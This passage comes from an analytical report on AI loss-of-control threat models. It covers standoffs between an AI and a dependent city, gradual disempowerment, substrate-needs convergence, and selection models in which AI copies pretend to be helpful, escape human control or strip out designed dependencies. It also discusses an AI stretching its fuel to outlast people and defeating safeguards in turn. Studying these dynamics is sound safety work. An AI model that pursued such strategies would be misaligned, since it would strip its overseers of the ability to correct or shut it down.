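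Ordinary software already causes problems of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days because they could repair the computers and keep using them. If the software itself were the danger, they would have to manage without it.

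When an AI and people depend on each other, the result of a standoff depends partly on how long each can keep functioning without the other. Suppose an AI has enough fuel and spare parts to run for 30 days without people. A city uses the AI to manage its payments and deliveries, and has enough food, medicine and cash to last 5 days without it. If each stops supplying the other, the city will run out 25 days before the AI does, so it will probably give in first, even though each needs the other just as much.

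Fallback systems such as paper records, manual controls and simpler software can change this. If a fallback replaces a share *f* of what the AI provided, the city draws on its stocks only for the rest. Stocks that would last *S* days without a fallback then last

H = S / (1−f)

| Share that the fallback replaces | City's holdout time | Who runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | City |
| 50% | 10 days | City |
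| 80% | 25 days | City |
| 90% | 50 days | AI |
| 95% | 100 days | AI |

To outlast the AI, the city needs a fallback that replaces more than 83% of the AI's work and starts quickly. If the fallback replaces a fraction *f* of the work and takes *d* days to start, the city can hold out for *d* + (*S* − *d*)/(1 − *f*) days. A fallback that replaces 90% of the work gives the city 32 days if it starts in two days, which is just enough to outlast the AI, but only 14 days if it starts in four.

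The AI might also stretch 30 days of fuel to as many as 300 by switching off nine tenths of its hardware. The city would then need a fallback that replaced more than 98% of the AI's work. But the AI would be far less capable during that time, so people might find another way to stop it.

If people can reach the off switch, the AI's 30 days no longer matter. People still have to replace the AI's work within the city's 5 days, perhaps by running an older model they trust. Fallback systems are therefore useful both for withholding supplies and for an ordinary shutdown.

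Britain's coal strikes show how much stocks can matter. In 1972, striking miners won a large pay rise after seven weeks, when power stations were short of coal and much of the country was having power cuts. By the time the miners began another national strike in March 1984, the government had built up large stocks, and power stations could burn more oil. The country still needed coal, but it could wait much longer for it. That strike lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners went back to work with no agreement. Stocks weren't the only reason, since many miners in Nottinghamshire had refused to join.

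People might give in well before a city ran out of anything. Patients could die on the first day, and a government would be under pressure to restore the service. A calculation based on how long supplies last probably overestimates how long people would hold out.

### Losing control without a standoff

People could also lose control gradually, without an attack or a moment when anyone considered using the switch. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

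If AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to satisfy its citizens, even if they could still vote. Companies would have less reason to respond to customers who had less money to spend. This resembles the dependence argument, but applies to institutions instead of machines. People could lose influence this way while AI hardware still needed human maintenance, because the need for a small number of maintenance workers would not give everyone else any influence.

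Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI decide. People would also stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, even before it could do the work. A city's ability to fall back on human workers could therefore deteriorate before AI was good enough to replace them. The effects could also spread from one area to another. For example, companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence the laws that govern it.

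Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the severe outcome, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. They think this could even lead to extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Oil-rich countries are a partial test of this argument. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens little and give them little political power, as the argument would predict, but they also spend generously on them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one with a large oil income. So governments can have reasons to answer to their citizens besides needing their taxes. But all these countries still need human workers, so they don't show what would happen if that need disappeared too.

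*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful as long as AI depends on human skills. If those skills declined too early, a society might be unable to maintain its chip plants and power grids, and AI progress would slow or stop. Gradual disempowerment is much easier to imagine if machines learn each skill before people lose it.

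Gradual loss of control still counts as loss of control under some definitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. It also quotes the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition would arguably cover a case where the off switch works but using it would do too much harm.

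### Keeping the ability to do without AI

Relying on AI does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. The paper points out that people can hand over a great deal of work and still keep the right to make decisions, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city that could switch to another system within its holdout time would have such a replacement, however much it used the AI from day to day.

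Some organisations already maintain manual alternatives to automated systems. After a cyberattack cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their skills. Both cases concern keeping up skills that people rarely need, though neither involved anything like a capable AI.

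Organisations could measure their own holdout times by running for a day or a week without AI and recording what stopped working. The exercises in the proposed British amendment would cover data centre operators, but the hospitals and banks that use the data centres need practice too. Exercises and spare staff cost money every year, which puts a company that pays for them at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. A government could require every bank or power company in its country to keep a working fallback, which would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

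## Whether a fully self-maintaining system could still be corrected

People can outlast an AI only if it needs something from them. If machines could mine their own materials, make their own chips and repair one another, premise 3 of the dependence argument would be false, and people could no longer withhold supplies the machines needed. People might still be able to stop or alter the machines, but self-repair would make both harder.

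### What people could still do

People could still switch off any machine they could reach, but a self-maintaining system would rebuild what it lost. If its hardware grows by a share *g* each year and people then disable a share *d*, it shrinks only if

d > g / (1 + g)

If the hardware grew by 10% a year, people would have to disable more than 9% of it each year. If it doubled every year, as Binder estimated for an economy with free labour, they would have to disable more than half.

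People could do better by choosing their targets. A system with a thousand data centres but only one chip plant would stop being self-sufficient if they destroyed the plant. If its accelerators failed at a rate of 9% a year, it would lose half of them in about eight years unless it built another plant first.

Altering the system could be harder than stopping it. Suppose 1,000 machines regularly compare their copies of the AI's weights and replace any copy that differs from the majority. If people loaded corrected weights onto 400 of them, the machines would restore the old version at the next comparison. The process that protects the AI from accidental changes would also undo deliberate ones, even if the AI did not object to them. Designers could include an override, such as a digital key that lets its holder change every copy, but they would have to keep the key safe.

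Correcting a fully self-maintaining system would depend mostly on its corrigibility, meaning whether it accepts correction. Designers might build one that is corrigible at first, but some researchers argue that it could not remain corrigible.

### The argument that no design would stay safe

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen call their argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material something runs on, such as silicon for a computer or living tissue for a person. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, concludes that no fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem could be compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only safe option would be not to build one.

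*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, the first post in the series, sets out the reasoning in nine steps. They come down to five claims:

1. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will vary in ways that even a superintelligence can't fully foresee.
2. Variants that are better at lasting and spreading will become more common.
3. No controller can track and correct enough of these effects to prevent this indefinitely.
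4. Machines and living things need different physical conditions.
5. Self-sustaining machines would outcompete living things.

If all five are true, the machines will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever aims their designers gave them. This can happen even if it isn't the AI's goal. Suppose one of its thousands of factories happens to order slightly more equipment than it needs. That factory grows, and new factories copy its methods because it produces more. After many such changes, much of the system might be growing only because growing parts become more numerous. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an earlier summary by Ellen, describes this as feedback, in which some of the machines' effects on the world help maintain or multiply the hardware that caused them.

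The second claim is the best supported. If variants differ in how well they spread and pass those differences on, natural selection follows almost by definition. An AI also almost certainly could not foresee everything, since any model of the world has to be simpler than the world. The dispute is mainly about how much variation there would be and whether a controller could keep it in check.

### How exact copying can be

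Natural selection needs differences to act on. Every human child has about 70 new mutations, but digital copying can be far more accurate. A machine can calculate a short code from a file, copy the file and calculate the code again. If the codes differ, it throws the copy away and tries again. A good code of *k* bits misses a random error with a probability of about 1 in 2^k. If machines make *N* copies and a share *q* of them are damaged, the expected number of damaged copies that pass the check is

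E = N × q / 2^k

If a million machines each copied the AI's weights once a day for a million years, and one copy in a hundred were damaged, there would be about 3.65 trillion damaged copies.

| Length of the code | Damaged copies that pass the check |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | About 850 |
| 64 bits | 0.0000002 |
| 128 bits | About 10^-26 |
| 256 bits | About 10^-65 |

The longest of these codes takes up 32 bytes, compared with a terabyte for the weights. In a discussion of Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, a critic claims that a well-designed AI could keep its copies from being corrupted more than "approximately 0 times until heat death", meaning the end of the universe. The arithmetic supports this for random errors in a stored file, provided the checking equipment works and a good copy survives.

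### Changes that the codes would miss

Defenders of the argument accept that codes can correct errors in stored bits, but they reply that most of the variation would come from the AI learning from new data, connecting its parts in new ways and building hardware that differed slightly from the old. A code can detect whether a file has changed, but not whether a change the AI made on purpose will have bad effects. If a mining robot learns to skip a safety stop because the stop slows it down, its new software can be copied without error and still be unsafe.

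This is a good reply to the claim that selection would have nothing to act on, but it doesn't show that the changes would be uncontrollable. An AI could freeze the software on most of its machines, allow learning in only a few places, and test any changes before releasing them. It would then adapt more slowly, and Ellen argues that machinery has to keep changing to survive in a changing world. But a system with no serious rivals might survive some delay.

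Ellen also argues that adding more monitoring makes the problem worse, because monitors are also parts that can interact with everything else. The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of parts. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs but about 10^301 possible groups, too many for any computer to check. Engineers instead restrict which parts can affect one another, so that most of the possible groups never matter.

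Ellen's essay comes closest to a proof when it cites a result by other researchers. They showed that somebody who controls a model's training can deliberately hide a fault so well that finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, even with full access to the model. That is a serious problem for anyone who inspects AI systems, but it doesn't show that such faults would arise by accident and then spread.

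A post on the Redwood Research blog, written with Westover and Khandelwal, proposes the more modest hypothesis that an AI might drift away from its intended aims after enough modifications, even if the people making them always choose the version that scores best on their tests. If the tests are unreliable and never change, the problems that remain will be the ones they cannot detect. For example, if each modification has a 0.1% chance of introducing a lasting problem that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such problem after 1,000 modifications is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The post says the hypothesis doesn't always hold, which makes it easier to defend than a claim of impossibility.

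### How much control would be enough

Most critics accept that some unwanted variants would appear. They doubt that the errors would build up until control failed. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a share *u* of the machines become unusually prone to growth each year by accident, these machines multiply at a rate *s* faster than the others, and the AI finds and removes them at a rate *d*. If *d* is greater than *s* and *u* is small, their share of the total settles at about

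u / (d − s)

With *u* at one in a million, *s* at 10% a year and *d* at 50%, two to three machines in a million would be of this kind at any time. If *d* were 5%, they would become the majority in about 216 years, or in about 115 years if the AI never noticed them.

Landry and Ellen's third claim is in effect that *d* can't stay above *s* for every kind of variant. Their best argument is that selection favours the variants inspectors miss, so a high average removal rate is not enough. But nobody has measured any of these rates, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof and says it argues only for plausibility. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender replied that people would first have to spend time understanding the shape of the argument.

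One critic of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent controller should do better. A defender cited Boeing in reply. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes. That is a fair example of small mistakes combining unexpectedly. But nobody died, and the failure didn't spread because regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them.

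Defenders say aircraft differ from AI in an important way, because aircraft don't learn and faulty ones don't multiply. Cancer is a closer comparison because cancer cells do multiply, and the immune system suppresses most but not all of them. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people, yet a smaller share of elephants seems to die of cancer. This is probably in part because elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. So control doesn't always get worse as a system grows, although this protection took a very long time to evolve and many animals died in the process.

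Critics add that a single coordinated AI might have no competitors. It could decide which factories to expand, so a factory that ordered too much wouldn't receive what it ordered. In the model, *s* might be zero. Defenders reply that the parts of one system can still compete, as cells do within a body. This reply is more convincing for software than for machinery. A cell contains nearly everything it needs to divide, but a robot doesn't contain the mines and chip plants needed to make another robot, so it would have to divert output from across the economy without anyone noticing.

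If substrate-needs convergence is true, an AI that cared about people could presumably recognize this and shut itself down before it changed. A defender of the theory objected that the AI might instead conclude that caring about people was hopeless and pursue something else. That seems an odd reason to stop caring, since people don't usually abandon those they love because they expect to fail them later. The stronger objection is that nobody knows how to build an AI that would care enough to shut itself down.

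It is also unknown how long all this would take. The danger would still be very serious if it arrived in 200 years but would hardly matter if it arrived in 200 billion. One reader suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. A defender said the argument doesn't assume this but gave no estimate.

### Whether machines and living things could share a planet

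Chip making uses temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and industry has already damaged much of the natural world. The dry nitrogen that protected the servers in Project Natick's sealed cylinder would suffocate a person, which adds a little support to the fourth claim.

But the nitrogen stayed inside the cylinder, and chip plants keep their dangerous chemicals indoors. Machines would make the whole planet uninhabitable only if they spread almost everywhere or stopped containing their waste. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that selection acts on every part of the system all the time, so sceptics have to explain why any place would remain off limits. This shifts the burden of proof to sceptics but doesn't show that no place would remain off limits. The post gives even less support for the fifth claim, that machines would outcompete life. It calls the claim plausible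 and says others have argued that it is likely.

The same post argues that people might avoid destroying the environment because they need clean air, food and water, so damage to nature eventually harms them. An AI that could operate without nature or people would have no such reason to stop. This is probably the argument's most useful point, and it applies even if the claim of impossibility is wrong.

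### What a mathematical model adds

Lo and Zhao's model of natural selection, in which families of AI copies gain by helping people if people then restore them after failures, also covers AI that can grow without people. Suppose a failure hits with probability *p* in each training cycle. Each copy leaves *m* copies after a normal cycle and *h* after a failure, without human help. The AI population grows in the long run if

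p × ln(h) + (1 − p) × ln(m) > 0

If each cycle has a 5% chance of failure and normal cycles bring 50% growth, *h* needs to be only about 0.00045. An AI could therefore keep growing without people even if it were bad at restoring itself and saved only one copy in 2,200 after each failure.

In the model, people survive if enough of the AI's activity helps them. The required share depends on how much helpful activity benefits them and how much selfish activity harms them. If the two effects are equally strong and people's own growth is negligible, half of the AI's activity has to be helpful. If selection favours a smaller share than people need to survive, and AIs can outgrow people without human help, the human population falls towards zero. Lo and Zhao prove this, but they assume that selfish activity harms people, so their proof doesn't support the claim that machines and living things have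 incompatible needs.

In the model, people can also keep their influence by rewarding helpful copies in normal times. If the rewards make up for the growth that copies lose by helping, selection favours complete helpfulness, however well the AIs can restore themselves. Suppose helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% and people identify helpful copies correctly 95% of the time. The reward then has to be worth at least 0.10 / (2 × 0.95 − 1), or 11%, of a copy's normal growth. People could probably provide this while they owned most of the chips and power stations, but it is hard to see what they could offer a machine economy much larger than their own.

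While people still decide which copies run, they can also penalise selfish ones by letting them make fewer new copies. A weak penalty doesn't make helping worthwhile. A very strong one can fail too, because people sometimes punish a helpful copy by mistake, and a selfish copy may do better by pretending to be helpful or escaping human control. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to a case in which helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%.

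| How often people misjudge a copy | Weakest penalty that works | Strongest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 56% |
| 20% | 16% | 28% |
| 30% | None works | None works |

The effects of such penalties might not last after people lose control. If people treat all copies alike from then on and helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, the number of fully helpful copies relative to selfish ones falls by about 92% over 50 AI generations, or one human generation in the model. With better-directed help, the change can be much slower. In three simulated cases, AIs were still helpful at least 87% of the time during the first human generation, but the share eventually fell to between 20% and 48%, typically over 12 to 45 human generations. An AI's good behaviour in the first decades of independence would therefore be weak evidence of how it would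 behave later.

In the model, selection can only act on the kinds of AI that exist. If every family is helpful at least 90% of the time and copying is exact, the population's helpfulness can't fall below 90%. So the critics' point about copying matters here too, although the AIs would also have to avoid learning new behaviour. Both coexistence and human extinction are possible in the model, which fits poorly with the claim that no self-sufficient system could ever be safe.

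### Machines designed to need people

If machines are dangerous because they don't depend on people, designers could deliberately make them dependent. Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote the survey of self-replicating machines with Freitas, proposed such a design in the 1990s. A central computer would broadcast each step for building a copy, and because the machines would not store the instructions themselves, they would stop building if the broadcast stopped.

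Other designs make the machine depend on materials or conditions it cannot supply itself. It might need a vital part that it cannot make, so its closure never reaches 100%. Freitas and Merkle note that some very precise molecular construction might work only at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which would make it harder for such machines to multiply in the open. They also describe remotely controlled LEGO machines that could assemble copies of themselves only with fixed equipment around them.

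| What the machine needs | How people would stop it multiplying | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Turn off the transmitter | A stored copy of the instructions |
| A vital part it cannot make | Stop supplying the part | A substitute, or a plant that makes the part |
| Extreme cold | Stop the cooling | Its own cooling plant |
| Fixed equipment | Remove the equipment | The ability to build the equipment |

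Biologists have tested this idea on microbes. In 2015 teams at Harvard and Yale altered the bacterium *E. coli* so that it could not make several essential proteins without an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. The Harvard team found no survivors in its best strains when the amino acid was missing, which put the escape rate below about 2 in a trillion cells. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of one in 100 million. Strains with only one altered protein escaped much more often, because a single mutation could be enough to let them live without the amino acid.

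Even with an escape rate that low, a very large population might not stay contained. A tonne of bacteria contains about 10^18 cells, so up to 2 million could escape, and containment might fail if even one of them could multiply. There would be far fewer machines. With the same escape rate, a billion robots would have 0.002 escapes on average.

Bacteria escape their safeguards by chance, whereas an AI could deliberately look for ways around its own. If two independent safeguards each fail in one in a million cells, both fail in about one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply to an AI that can study both safeguards and remove them one after the other. An AI could also make its stock of vital parts and its fuel last longer by switching off most of its machines.

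A more basic weakness of broadcast instructions is that a capable AI could probably write them itself, while the simple machines they work well for can't. If the AI also ran the transmitter, people would have no control.

Competition would give AIs a reason to remove such limits even if none of them planned to escape. In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs switch abruptly from helping people to investing in self-restoration. In one example, people correctly identify helpful copies 95% of the time, and helping carries a 10% penalty. The AIs help about 45% of the time until investing in themselves becomes nine times as productive as a baseline equal to people's own restoration capacity, and then they stop helping altogether.

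A system that could already make its own chips could probably learn to make most other vital parts. Making it depend on a part that people supply would therefore work best as a way to delay it and give people warning. The part should be hard to make without a large, specialised plant, because inspectors could look for such a plant while people still controlled the supply. Chip licences that expire could add another limit, but the AI might attack the licensing system too. Designers would also have to resist pressure from customers, who would pay more for machines that kept working when deliveries stopped.
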